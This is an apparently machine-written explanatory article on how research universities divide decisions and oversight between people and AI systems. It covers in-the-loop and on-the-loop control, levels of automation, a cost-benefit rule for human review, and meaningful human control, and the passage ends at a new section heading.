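# Human-AI partnership in research universities: how decisions and oversight are divided

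## Who decides what in a university that uses AI

Human–AI partnership in a research university means dividing academic work, and the decisions that go with it, between people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of these systems build on large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and produce text, code and analysis on request. Some are AI agents, which use tools to carry out several steps towards a goal with little human input between steps. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) reports that about half of the researchers in a large survey at two German research organisations said they used AI mainly to speed up their work. AI is also used in peer review, admissions, marking and misconduct cases. In each use, somebody has to decide whether the output counts, and somebody has to check it. Universities find this harder to arrange than most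 organisations do because so many different people in and around them have the power to decide.

### How a university spreads authority

A principal investigator, the researcher who leads a funded project, chooses its questions and methods. A doctoral supervisor guides a student's thesis, but examiners, often including one from another university, decide whether it passes. Admissions staff or departmental committees choose the students. Ethics boards decide whether research on people may go ahead. Journals decide what to publish and funders decide which projects to pay for, both independently of the university.

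In the United States, the *Statement on Government of Colleges and Universities* sets out how authority should be divided within a university. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) drew it up in 1966 with two bodies that represent colleges and their governing boards. Under its principles, the governing board has final legal authority but entrusts administration to the president and deans, and teaching and research to the faculty. The faculty has primary responsibility for the curriculum, teaching methods, research and academic appointments. It also sets degree requirements and determines when a student has met them. The board or president should overrule the faculty only in exceptional circumstances, and should give reasons. The statement is not law and was not meant as a blueprint for a particular campus. Still, under these principles, a president who wanted one central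 office to run all AI-assisted marking would be intruding on the faculty's responsibility for teaching.

The law further limits what university managers can decide. Under the Common Rule, the US regulation on research with human subjects (available in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations), university officials may reject a study that an ethics board has approved, but they may not approve one without the board's approval. The board can also suspend or end its approval if researchers don't follow its requirements. When several US institutions run a study together, they must, with some exceptions, rely on a single ethics board, so the people who can stop a project may work at a different university from the people running it.

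Examiners have a similar protection in England and Wales. The part of the Higher Education Act 2004 headed *Review of student complaints* excludes matters of academic judgment from the national complaints scheme. Universities' internal procedures can set a similar limit. Under the University of Cambridge's *Academic Judgment* guidance, complaint and review procedures cannot interfere with the ordinary operation of academic judgment, which rests on the scholarly expertise of staff. A student can complain that the examiners broke their own procedure, but not that the essay deserved a better mark.

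*Universities as Specific and Incomplete Organisations* (Kehm, 2013) reviews sociological theory going back to the 1970s that describes universities as "loosely coupled", meaning that their parts work side by side with little need to coordinate. Christine Musselin, one of the scholars Kehm discusses, adds that it is hard to trace a good result in teaching or research back to the task that produced it, so formal structures and ordinary management tools have little effect. Academics also tend to identify with their discipline more than with their employer, and networks of outside partners cut across the chain of command. European reforms have since given university leaders more power, but Kehm finds that the effects were uneven and that universities often adapted on the surface while older norms still governed daily practice. The paper is a review of theory and predates LLMs, but it gives a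 reason to expect that a rule from the vice-chancellor's office about checking AI output will change little in a laboratory unless the principal investigator, or a journal or funder she depends on, also cares about it.

No single manager can assign people to check AI for every decision in the table below. Procedures differ between countries and departments, so the entries give the usual pattern. The last column is based on reasoning about how each procedure runs, not on measurement.

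| Decision | What the AI does | Who signs | Who bears the harm of an error | How soon the error shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a research question | Searches the literature, generates and ranks hypotheses | Principal investigator; also the funder, if the project needs a new grant | The team that spends years on a poor question; the funder | Years, or never, since nobody runs the study that the team passed over |
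| Approving an analysis | Cleans data, writes and runs code, drafts the result | Supervisor or principal investigator, then every co-author at submission | The student whose thesis rests on it; anyone who acts on the finding | Days if a colleague reruns the code, otherwise years |
| Reviewing a paper | Summarises the manuscript, drafts criticisms | The reviewer signs the report; the editor decides | Authors of a sound paper that the journal rejects; readers of a flawed one that it prints | Months or years for a wrong acceptance; a wrong rejection seldom comes to light |
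| Admitting an applicant | Scores or sorts applications, summarises statements | Admissions officer or departmental committee | The applicant | A year or so for a wrong offer; a wrong refusal almost never shows |
| Marking work | Proposes a mark and feedback | Examiner, then the examination board | The student; later, employers who trust the degree | Weeks if the student queries a low mark; a generous mark rarely draws a query |
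| Finding misconduct | Estimates how likely it is that a machine wrote the text | Misconduct officer or disciplinary panel | The accused student | At once to an innocent student; months to the university, through an appeal |

Wrong refusals are the hardest of these errors to find, because a university does not learn how an applicant it turned away would have done. If it judges an AI tool by the mistakes it discovers, it will undercount wrong refusals. Misconduct cases are the exception, because an innocent student knows straight away that the panel got it wrong, though knowing this may not help much. Dickinson (2025), in *Academic judgement?*, questions whether the exemption for academic judgment can hold if flawed detection tools leave students unable to challenge an allegation.

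Research errors can pass every internal approval and be found only when outsiders check the work. Zheng and colleagues recount the case of A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory for making inorganic materials. Its developers first reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. Other scientists then challenged both the identification of the products and their novelty. According to a later correction, the compounds were new to the prediction platform but not necessarily to science. A manual reanalysis of the X-ray data confirmed 36 of the 40 syntheses retained in the corrected analysis and left four inconclusive.

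### In, on and out of the loop

Suppose a doctoral student has test scores from 600 pupils, taken before and after a new teaching method was introduced. An AI agent cleans the file, fits a statistical model, draws the charts and writes a summary reporting that the method raised scores. The supervisor has to approve the analysis before it goes into the thesis and a joint paper.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) distinguishes three ways to divide control between a person and an AI system. With a human in the loop, the system takes no action without a person's approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself and reports to a person who guides it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts independently, perhaps after some initial guidance.

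The phrase "human in the loop" causes confusion because it has more than one origin. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the model. A supervisor who rates a chatbot's answers so that the company can improve it is in the loop in the machine-learning sense, but has not made any decision about a student's thesis.

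Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a cleaner test, which amounts to asking what happens if the person does nothing. If no output can take effect, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the output takes effect anyway, but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. The supervisor whose signature the thesis needs is in the loop, however routine her signature has become. She would be on the loop if the agent posted new results every night to a folder that the co-authors used, and she could withdraw them. If the results fed straight into the next analysis and nobody could intervene, people would be out of the loop. (Scales of "levels of automation" grade the machine's share of authority more finely.)

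A supervisor who is on the loop might watch the agent as it works and stop it if necessary. She might instead read its log once a week, which is too late to affect results already in use but can change later ones. Or she might set limits beforehand, such as a ban on dropping pupils from the data, and revise them after seeing how the agent behaves. One person can also be in the loop for the thesis and on the loop for data cleaning.

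Human oversight is the task, given to a named person or body, of watching, checking, correcting or stopping an AI system. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) defines it similarly, as supervision by at least one natural person who typically has the authority to influence the system's operation or effects. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress that oversight must be set up deliberately. Somebody has to assign people to it, train them and give them a place in the organisation.

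Writers disagree about whether a human in the loop is an overseer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* treats the arrangement as a common form of oversight. Baum and Laux hold that an overseer, in that role, stands outside the process, and that someone who clicks "approve" on everything without real judgment is not overseeing anything. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters in practice because the supervisor who checks the paper is also a co-author who wants it published. Baum and Laux accept that sometimes nobody else can plausibly do the checking, and recommend adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation.

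Gaube and colleagues describe three possible levels of oversight: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the AI performs across many tasks, and compliance oversight of whether everyone follows the rules. In a university, the supervisor could check individual analyses, a departmental specialist could track errors across many projects, and a research integrity officer could enforce the rules. The specialist's job is probably the easiest to neglect, since hardly anyone in a loosely coupled institution sees more than a few projects.

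### Authority, accountability and reliance

The agent did nearly all the work on the pupils' scores, but it formally decided nothing. Decision authority is the right to turn a proposal or recommendation into a decision that takes effect. Zheng and colleagues separate it from the activity and from whoever performs it. They treat it as specific to each action, so one party may propose, another may run the experiment and a third may stop it. In Co-Scientist, one of their examples, AI agents generate and rank hypotheses, and a human scientist selects which ones to test in experiments. An AI "critic" in such a system may find a serious flaw and still have no power to halt the work.

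People with formal authority can also have less control than they appear to. If the agent tried twelve statistical models and showed the supervisor one, her approval covers much less than her signature suggests. Her signature is a decision gate, a point at which work stops until an accountable person approves the next step. It amounts to meaningful human control only if she has the information, time, competence and power to change the outcome. Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that the person who authorises must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks and override the recommendation. Otherwise the checkpoint risks becoming "ceremonial". A supervisor's approval is close to ceremonial when she has twenty minutes and a summary but no access to the code.

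Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. The supervisor owes an explanation to the journal's editor, and perhaps to a misconduct committee, but the agent owes none to anyone. Zheng and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean a traceable record of who proposed what and why the team kept or rejected it. Such a record makes decisions easier to question, but someone still has to question them. Gaube and colleagues warn about the opposite failure, in which an organisation holds people responsible for harm they have no means to prevent.

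Even a supervisor with full authority may check badly. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation over contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. If the agent dropped 90 pupils who missed the second test, most of them weak readers, and the supervisor did not notice because no warning appeared, she made an error of omission. If the agent treated "99" as a real score and she accepted it despite seeing that the codebook uses 99 for an absent pupil, she made an error of commission. Experimenters have produced both types of error in the laboratory.

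Over-reliance means accepting AI output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both terms apply whatever the cause: a supervisor can over-rely because she is biased towards the machine or because she ran out of time. How often she intervenes is a poor measure of either. Suppose an AI agent produces 100 analyses and 10 are wrong. If she signs them all, she accepts 10 errors. If she sends back 10 at random, she will on average catch one error, reject nine sound analyses and accept nine errors, even though she intervened as often as a colleague who sent back only the 10 wrong ones.

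### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can clarify what an arrangement requires and rule some arrangements out. For example, people cannot veto a result that takes effect before they see it. But theory cannot show how supervisors behave. A proposal for a new arrangement describes what someone would have to build and who would be in charge, but it does not show whether the arrangement works in practice. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework has not yet been tested in real scientific settings.

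Laboratory experiments are the best way to find causes. An experimenter who gives some participants wrong advice, or changes how the advice appears, can measure the effect on their answers. But the tasks are usually short, with little at stake. Experiments on research work are closer to the supervisor's situation, because an AI system attempts actual research with and without human approval. In these experiments, it matters who did the evaluating, since developers who test their own system may choose measures or cases that flatter it. It also matters whether the comparison allowed for the extra computing and human time that one arrangement used.

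Field deployments show what reviewers or staff do when the decision is real, but they identify causes only when the organisers also set up a fair comparison group. Case reports prove that a particular failure can happen and often show how, but they are weak evidence of how common it is because they depend on someone having complained. For example, the OIA, the ombudsman service for student complaints in England and Wales, has published case summaries on AI and academic misconduct, but the six counted in Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* cannot be used to calculate an error rate for detection software.

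Surveys can measure how many people report using AI, and for what, but respondents who believe they check carefully may be mistaken. Observing people over months or years can reveal changes in skill that a single session would not, though much else changes in that time. Laws, funders' conditions and university policies establish who has the duty to check and who has the power to stop, but they are weak evidence of what happens in a laboratory or an examination board because, as Kehm says, universities often adopt a new form of management in words while academics carry on much as before.

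## Theory: ways to divide decisions between people and AI

### Levels and functions of automation

"In the loop" and "on the loop" are only two positions on a longer scale. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels, from full human control to full automation. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reprints their list, and the table below paraphrases it. The last column applies the list to an invented case, a university that uses AI to award small research grants to its own staff.

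| Level | What the computer does | In awarding grants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The panel reads everything and picks the winners |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Software lists every eligible application |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The AI sends the panel a shortlist |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The AI proposes a list of winners |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The awards go out once the chair signs |
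| 6 | Allows a person a limited time to veto, then acts | The awards go out on Friday unless the chair objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | The awards go out and the chair receives the list |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person who asks | The chair can look the awards up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only if its own rules call for it | The chair hears only about awards that the system classes as unusual |
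| 10 | Acts alone and takes no account of people | Nobody at the university can see or change an award |

Baum and Laux's gate becomes a switch between levels 5 and 6. The AI needs a person's approval to act at level 5, but at level 6 it acts unless a person stops it. If the chair is on holiday and doesn't respond, the AI therefore holds the money at level 5 and pays it out at level 6.

A single scale of automation poorly describes a job with several parts. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, each of which can be automated to a different level. They argued that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so designers should choose each level mainly by its effect on the workload, situational awareness, complacency and skill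 loss of the people who remain. The reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision are secondary criteria.

Suppose a university receives 200 applications for 20 grants. An AI system takes the details from each form and looks up the applicant's publications. It scores each application against the published criteria, ranks all 200 and sends the top 40 to a panel of academics, who choose the winners. It then emails refusals to the other 160 applicants.

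Here the AI acquires and analyses the information almost alone, since nobody on the panel repeats its reading. For the 40 applicants on the shortlist, the decision is at level 3, because the AI narrows the field and people choose. For the other 160, the AI both decides and acts, at level 7 if the research office receives the list of refusals and at level 8 if someone has to ask for it. A university's claim that its system "only shortlists" is therefore accurate for only one applicant in five. After several rounds, panel members may also forget what a typical weak application looks like, which would make it harder to notice if the AI began to rank good ones low.

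The four functions are harder to separate in an AI agent. It may read one application, decide it needs the applicant's earlier papers, and fetch them before it scores anything. The four-function model still helps, because someone can ask whether a person could have seen and changed each step.

Shneiderman makes the more basic objection that the ten levels form a single line, so every gain in automation means some loss of human control. (Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.) Shneiderman puts automation and human control on separate axes and argues that designers can often raise both. For example, a modern camera automates a great deal, but its owner still feels in charge of the picture.

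Shneiderman doesn't want human control and automation to both be high in every case. Airbags and pacemakers have to act before anyone could intervene, so their safety depends on careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. With piano playing or cycling, the point is to do the activity yourself. He also warns against too much automation and too much human control. The designers of an automatic flight control system on the Boeing 737 MAX believed that it could not fail, so the manual didn't mention it and pilots weren't trained to override it. Too much human control can also be deadly, which is why some trains have systems that stop the driver from taking a curve too fast. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the framework and treats over-automation and over-control as distinct risks.

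In a grant system with high automation and high control, the AI would still read all 200 applications, but the panel would set the weight of each criterion, see how changing a weight affected the ranking, and be able to open any application and move it up from the bottom. Shneiderman shows with examples that such designs are possible, but not that a committee would use the controls. A panel that never changes the weights has no more influence than one that cannot change them. Also, the owner in his camera example sees a bad picture at once, whereas the panel may never learn that it refused a good project.

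### Choosing which tasks to delegate

These models describe how far a task has been automated, but not which tasks people should delegate. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, proposed that four factors affect people's willingness to delegate: how difficult the task is, how much is at risk, how much they trust the AI, and how motivated they are to do the task themselves. They defined four degrees of delegation. In the second, the person leads and the AI assists ("machine in the loop"). In the third, the AI leads and asks the person for suggestions or confirmation ("human in the loop").

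They tested this with 100 tasks, from cleaning the house to medical diagnosis, in an online survey of paid US participants. Each person rated one task and chose a degree of delegation. Across 992 usable responses, participants favoured designs in which the person leads. No task had an average rating that favoured full automation, with four or five people rating each. Trust correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate, especially belief in the AI's ability and in its alignment with the person's own values. Participants were less willing to delegate tasks they thought needed social skills or creativity. Ratings of risk did not correlate significantly with willingness to delegate.

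The sample for each task was small, the raters often disagreed, and the survey came before today's language models. It also measured what people wanted, which may differ from what works. Still, a university that lets each department decide what to automate should worry about the result for risk. Staff who delegate whatever they trust the AI to do may give little weight to the harm an error would cause, and the applicants who would suffer that harm take no part in the decision.

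Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, assign AI one of three roles based on a task's risk and complexity. AI can act autonomously on simple, low-risk tasks, such as approving routine leave requests, and assists people with tasks in the middle. When both risk and complexity are high, as in some medical diagnoses, people make the decision and AI takes an adversarial role, looking for weaknesses in their decision. The preferences of the people involved can override these assignments, since some patients value a human doctor even if a machine is as accurate.

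Under this approach, the grant system needs to be split into separate tasks. Checking that each form is complete is simple and low-risk, so the AI can do it alone. Judging whether a project is original is complex, and if it is also high-risk, the panel should rank the applications first. The AI should then challenge the ranking, for example by pointing out that two projects with the same weakness received very different scores. This reverses the order in the system described above, in which the panel saw only the applications the AI had let through.

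The AI's role depends on who rates the risk. The research office may see a grant of a few thousand pounds as an intermediate risk, so the AI may propose and the panel decide. A junior researcher whose contract ends in the summer would rate the risk higher. The four functions helped to show where the AI had already decided, whereas Afroogh and colleagues recommend what its role should be. This makes their model more useful, but also makes it easier for an administrator to get the answer they already prefer.

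Afroogh and colleagues write that effective collaboration leaves no justification for people to work entirely without AI, but they also cite medical research in which avoiding AI altogether gave better results for some patients at intermediate risk, where uncertainty was highest. The medical finding is the safer guide because it allows that AI may make a decision worse. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that their framework still needs validation in particular fields.

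### Formal authority and effective influence

Zheng and colleagues build their distinction between doing a task and having authority over it into their 9A Framework. The framework starts with a map that lists each activity, the actor who does it (a person, an AI system or a group) and the authority to make the decisions that follow. The other six As concern how the participants coordinate their work and how to evaluate the result. In one of their examples, the research system AutoResearchClaw, AI agents can move from stage to stage by themselves except at set checkpoints, where a researcher decides whether the work continues. In another, the Virtual Lab, an AI "principal investigator" directs discussions among AI scientists, while a human researcher sets the objective and can redirect the inquiry.

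Whoever controls which hypotheses or evidence reach the decision-maker can influence the outcome without formal authority to approve it. The first three columns of the table below map the grant system as Zheng and colleagues suggest, and the last adds who is likely to influence the result in practice.

| Activity | Actor | Formal authority | Likely influence in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the criteria | Research committee | Research committee | The administrator who turns the criteria into instructions for the AI |
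| Scoring applications | AI system | Research office, which accepts the scores | The AI system and its supplier |
| Drawing up the shortlist | AI system | Panel chair, who approves the 40 | The AI system, because the chair never sees number 41 |
| Choosing 20 winners | Panel | Panel | The panel, working from the AI's order and summaries |
| Changing the model or the cut-off | Supplier or research office | Often nobody by name | The supplier, whenever it updates the model |

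The panel has full authority over which applications win but very little influence over which are refused. The administrator who chose a cut-off of 40 may have thought of it as a technical setting, but it decided the outcome of 160 applications. The last row is the easiest to forget. Zheng and colleagues treat changing the rules of authorisation as an action that itself requires authority. They suggest that people can delegate routine, reversible actions widely, but should require stronger authorisation for those that are costly or hard to undo.

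Zheng and colleagues caution that giving people more information, such as explanations or confidence scores, has not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. The panel would probably benefit more from reading 20 applications drawn at random from the 160 than from seeing such information for each ranking, because the sample would give it some evidence that the AI had not selected.

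### When human review pays

Human review costs time and creates errors of its own, so it is not always worth having. Let p be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, and L the loss when a wrong output takes effect. Without review, the expected loss on each output is p·L. If a reviewer catches a share d of the errors, this falls to p·(1 − d)·L. But the review costs c per output. The reviewer will also overturn a share f of the correct outputs, at a loss of M each time, which adds (1 − p)·f·M. Review pays if the total is smaller than p·L, and this simplifies to:

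p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·M

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose the AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time (p = 0.05) and each uncaught error costs £1,000 (L = 1000). Each review costs £10 (c = 10). The reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors (d = 0.6) but wrongly overturns 4 per cent of correct outputs (f = 0.04), at a loss of £200 each (M = 200). In 1,000 outputs, the reviewer catches 30 of the 50 errors, which saves £30,000. The reviews cost £10,000, and overturning 38 of the 950 correct outputs costs another £7,600. Review therefore gains £12,400, or £12.40 per output.

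If the reviewer catches only 30 per cent of errors (d = 0.3), the saving drops to £15,000 while the costs stay the same. Review then loses £2.60 per output, so the university would do better without it. With these numbers, review breaks even when the reviewer catches just over 35 per cent of errors.

A reviewer who signs everything has d = 0 and f = 0, and wastes the £10 each time. A reviewer who sends outputs back at random does more harm, because most outputs are correct, so the more she sends back, the more the university loses.

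Review can also stop being worth its cost as AI improves. With d still at 0.6 and the other values unchanged, this happens once the AI's error rate falls below about 3 per cent. In practice d may fall as well. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, note that when a system works reliably it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks, and that a long run without bad consequences can lead to "learned carelessness". A larger L makes review worthwhile at lower error rates. If each error cost £10,000, review would still be well worth its cost at an error rate of 2 per cent.

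The rule assumes that a reviewer who catches an error also corrects it, and that all errors are equally serious. It covers only one review, so deciding where to put several reviews in a workflow needs a fuller model. The hardest number to find is usually d. Experimenters have measured it for some tasks, but few universities know it for their own staff. A university could estimate it by planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many the reviewers find. Even p is uncertain for wrong refusals, because they seldom come to light.

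### What makes control meaningful

The rule shows whether a check is worth doing, but not whether the person doing it is in control. The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments wanted people to remain in control of, and responsible for, the use of lethal force. Few of them spelled out what this meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to define it, and argues that being in the loop is not enough. Someone whose job is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop, but has neither the information nor the options to control anything.

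Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it would have responded to strong reasons to act otherwise and was their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include machines and arrive at two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

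Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter to those reasons, so that its behaviour would change to match if either were different. For example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but someone then noticed that it was tracking the background rather than the animal. Most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

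An AI trained on past grant decisions could go wrong in the same way, by ranking well-known laboratories highly because they had won before. The university could test for this by submitting the same application under the names of a famous and an obscure department, then adding a serious flaw to the method while keeping the name the same. If the ranking changed with the name but not with the flaw, the AI would not be tracking the university's reasons for awarding grants.

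Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may have been incapable of driving safely when he crashed but is responsible because he chose to drink beforehand.

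The same person has to understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will take responsibility for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Similarly, a university awards panel could use an AI model without anyone meeting both requirements. The supplier's engineers may know that the model reads equations badly but assume that the panel will make up for it, while the panel's chair knows she is responsible for the awards but thinks the model reads equations well. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes the purpose of such control as avoiding responsibility gaps, in which no moral agent is responsible.

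Neither condition requires a person to act at the last moment. A well-tested system can run by itself and still be under meaningful human control, provided it tracks the right reasons and a suitable person is responsible for it. Control does not guarantee a good result. A university could be in control of an AI that carries out a bad policy, such as rewarding whichever laboratories already have the most money. The theory also does not specify whose reasons count. A research office that wants quick decisions and an applicant who wants a careful reading could both accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether the system meets it.

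Sterz and colleagues look at the overseer instead of the system. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if, and only if, she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power.** She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For an AI that assesses university applications, it may be enough if she can overrule or disregard a recommendation and report problems to the supplier. A "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that nobody considers by default, doesn't count.
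- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation, including the risks, the ways of intervening and their likely effects. She does not need perfect knowledge.
- **Self-control.** She can choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who overruled an admissions system whenever it ranked people of colour highly would have plenty of power, but his oversight would be ineffective.

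According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. They don't specify that threshold, so their list is useful for finding gaps in an arrangement but poor for certifying that it is complete.

A university could improve one condition while damaging another. If the chair has to file a report each time she overrules the AI, she may pay closer attention, or she may let a bad ranking stand because she doubts she could justify changing it. Seeing the AI's ranking first can also pull her judgment towards it. Sterz and colleagues discuss showing people the AI's output only after they have formed a view of the case, though the panel would then need more time for reading.

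Some evidence links these conditions to how overseers feel. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. This finding concerns perceived control and does not show that giving people a choice prevents crashes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) extends the four conditions with ideas from work design and suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make overseers more likely to have fitting intentions. It acknowledges that design may not stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

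### The person left at the end

Automation tends to weaken these conditions when people need them most. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this problem in industrial plants. Designers automate what they can because they think people are unreliable, and leave the rest to human operators. The operators have to watch a process in which little happens, a task people do badly, and take over when it fails. The more reliable the automation is, the less practice they have had by then, and the cases that reach them are the hard ones.

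Sterz and colleagues report a version of this criticism for AI. An organisation often brings in AI because it expects better decisions than its experts make, then asks those same experts to find the AI's mistakes. Academic work can partly avoid this problem because examiners and panel members usually have time to think and can redo the work, but only if they keep doing some of it themselves. A panel that has read only AI shortlists for five years is out of practice, much like an operator who has not run the plant by hand.

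A person who oversees an AI system may take the blame if that oversight fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the responsibility and so protects the technology's reputation, even though she had limited control over what the technology did.

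One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as it should have, but then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes were useless because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days before, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct gauge of the cooling water, so they had to judge its level from another tank, which stayed full. They mistakenly believed that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

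Newspaper headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but they were acting on wrong information in a control room that other people had designed. The managers knew about the faulty filters and had cut corners on valve testing. Focusing only on the operators hid the role of people who had more control over the operators' working conditions.

Elish chose these two or three case histories to explain a concept, and they cannot show how often this happens. The concept still fits universities uncomfortably well. Suppose the AI wrongly puts the best application in the 160, and the applicant complains. The chair has to explain the decision because she signed the shortlist, but she never saw the application, did not choose the model and had no say in the cut-off of 40. By Sterz and colleagues' account, she was not morally responsible for the refusal,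 because she lacked the knowledge and, in practice, the power to prevent it. The university might still record the matter as the chair's mistake and keep using the system.

### A signature at the end of a long workflow

In the earlier example of pupils' test scores, the AI agent analysed the data for a doctoral student. Suppose it now runs the whole project. In 20 steps over three weeks, it searches the literature, chooses the statistical method, cleans the data, analyses the results and drafts the paper. The supervisor receives 40 pages and has to sign them before they go to a journal.

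She has some causal power, since the paper cannot go out without her approval. But she can only accept or refuse the whole paper. If she objects to how the agent dropped absent pupils at step 6, every later step would have to be run again, and the deadline is Monday. Refusing is a real option, though an unattractive one. It would be a pseudo-option if the student and the other authors would submit the paper whatever she said.

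Her knowledge is weaker because she sees what the agent wrote about its work, but not the analyses it tried and left out. If she signs without checking those analyses, she takes on verification debt, because the paper's claims rest on steps nobody has examined. Reading 40 pages on a Sunday night makes self-control harder. Her intentions are also mixed, since she is a co-author.

The signature does no better on tracking and tracing. If she would have kept the absent pupils in the analysis but nobody asked her before step 6, her reasons could not affect what the agent did at that step. She knows she will answer for the paper, but she may not know how the agent tends to fail. Its developers may know that, but not know that anyone is using it to study reading.

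The supervisor's signature could still have positive expected value. If each of the 20 steps is right 98 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, about one workflow in three contains an error. With the other values from the earlier illustration, a ten-pound review would just pay for itself even if it caught only one faulty paper in twenty. But the supervisor would have signed the other nineteen faulty papers and would answer for each of them, so a weak check can save the university money overall while leaving the checker in a moral crumple zone.

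The final signature would show that she had exercised control if she had taken part at earlier steps, when she could still change the result. For example, she might have agreed the rules for absent pupils before the agent saw the data, approved the statistical method, and asked a colleague to rerun the analysis from the original file. Without such involvement, a signature after step 20 helps a journal identify who is accountable, but it is poor evidence that anyone was in control.

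### When no human check is better

Some tasks are better left without a human check. Shneiderman argues this for tasks that must be done faster than a person can react, but that rarely applies in a university, where most decisions take weeks. A more relevant reason is that review does harm when reviewers catch few errors and overturn many correct outputs. It also uses attention that a panel could have spent on a harder decision.

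Some evidence suggests that adding a person can make results worse. Afroogh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were largest where the AI alone outperformed the person, while the combination brought gains where the person was better. This supports dropping the human check on tasks where the AI is clearly better, but it doesn't show that the AI is better at ranking grant applications, a task with no agreed right answer to measure it against.

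Zheng and colleagues favour careful arrangements for consequential research decisions, but accept that mostly autonomous work may suit tasks that are bounded, low-risk and easy to verify. Converting references to a journal's format is one example. Another is checking that an application has all its attachments, provided that a wrongly rejected applicant can simply send the file again.

People can also check only the cases where the AI is uncertain. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the AI produces a set of possible answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. A person chooses when the set has several answers, and a single answer stands without review. This made decisions more accurate for certain tasks, but the person will not see cases in which the AI is confidently wrong.

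The case for removing a human check is much weaker when the person who would suffer from an error has no say in the decision. The review rule adds the university's costs to the applicant's losses as if the same person bore both. An applicant whose career depends on the grant may want a person to read the application, even if that reader is no more accurate than the machine, and may need someone who can explain a refusal. The law also requires human oversight for some uses of AI, regardless of how the costs and losses compare.

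A system still needs human control even when no one checks each output. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, someone must understand the system and accept responsibility for it. For the missing-attachment check, a named member of the research office could test the system before each round and review a random sample of its rejections afterwards. That person would need the authority to switch it off if the error rate rose.

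## Proposals: partnership models for university research

A named official can oversee an automatic check for missing attachments. Oversight of AI in doctoral research is harder to arrange, because a doctorate lasts for years and much of its purpose is to teach the student. Several academics have proposed ways to bring AI into this kind of research. They argue from experience and theory, and offer no experimental evidence that their arrangements make research more reliable or teach students more.

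### Student, supervisor and AI

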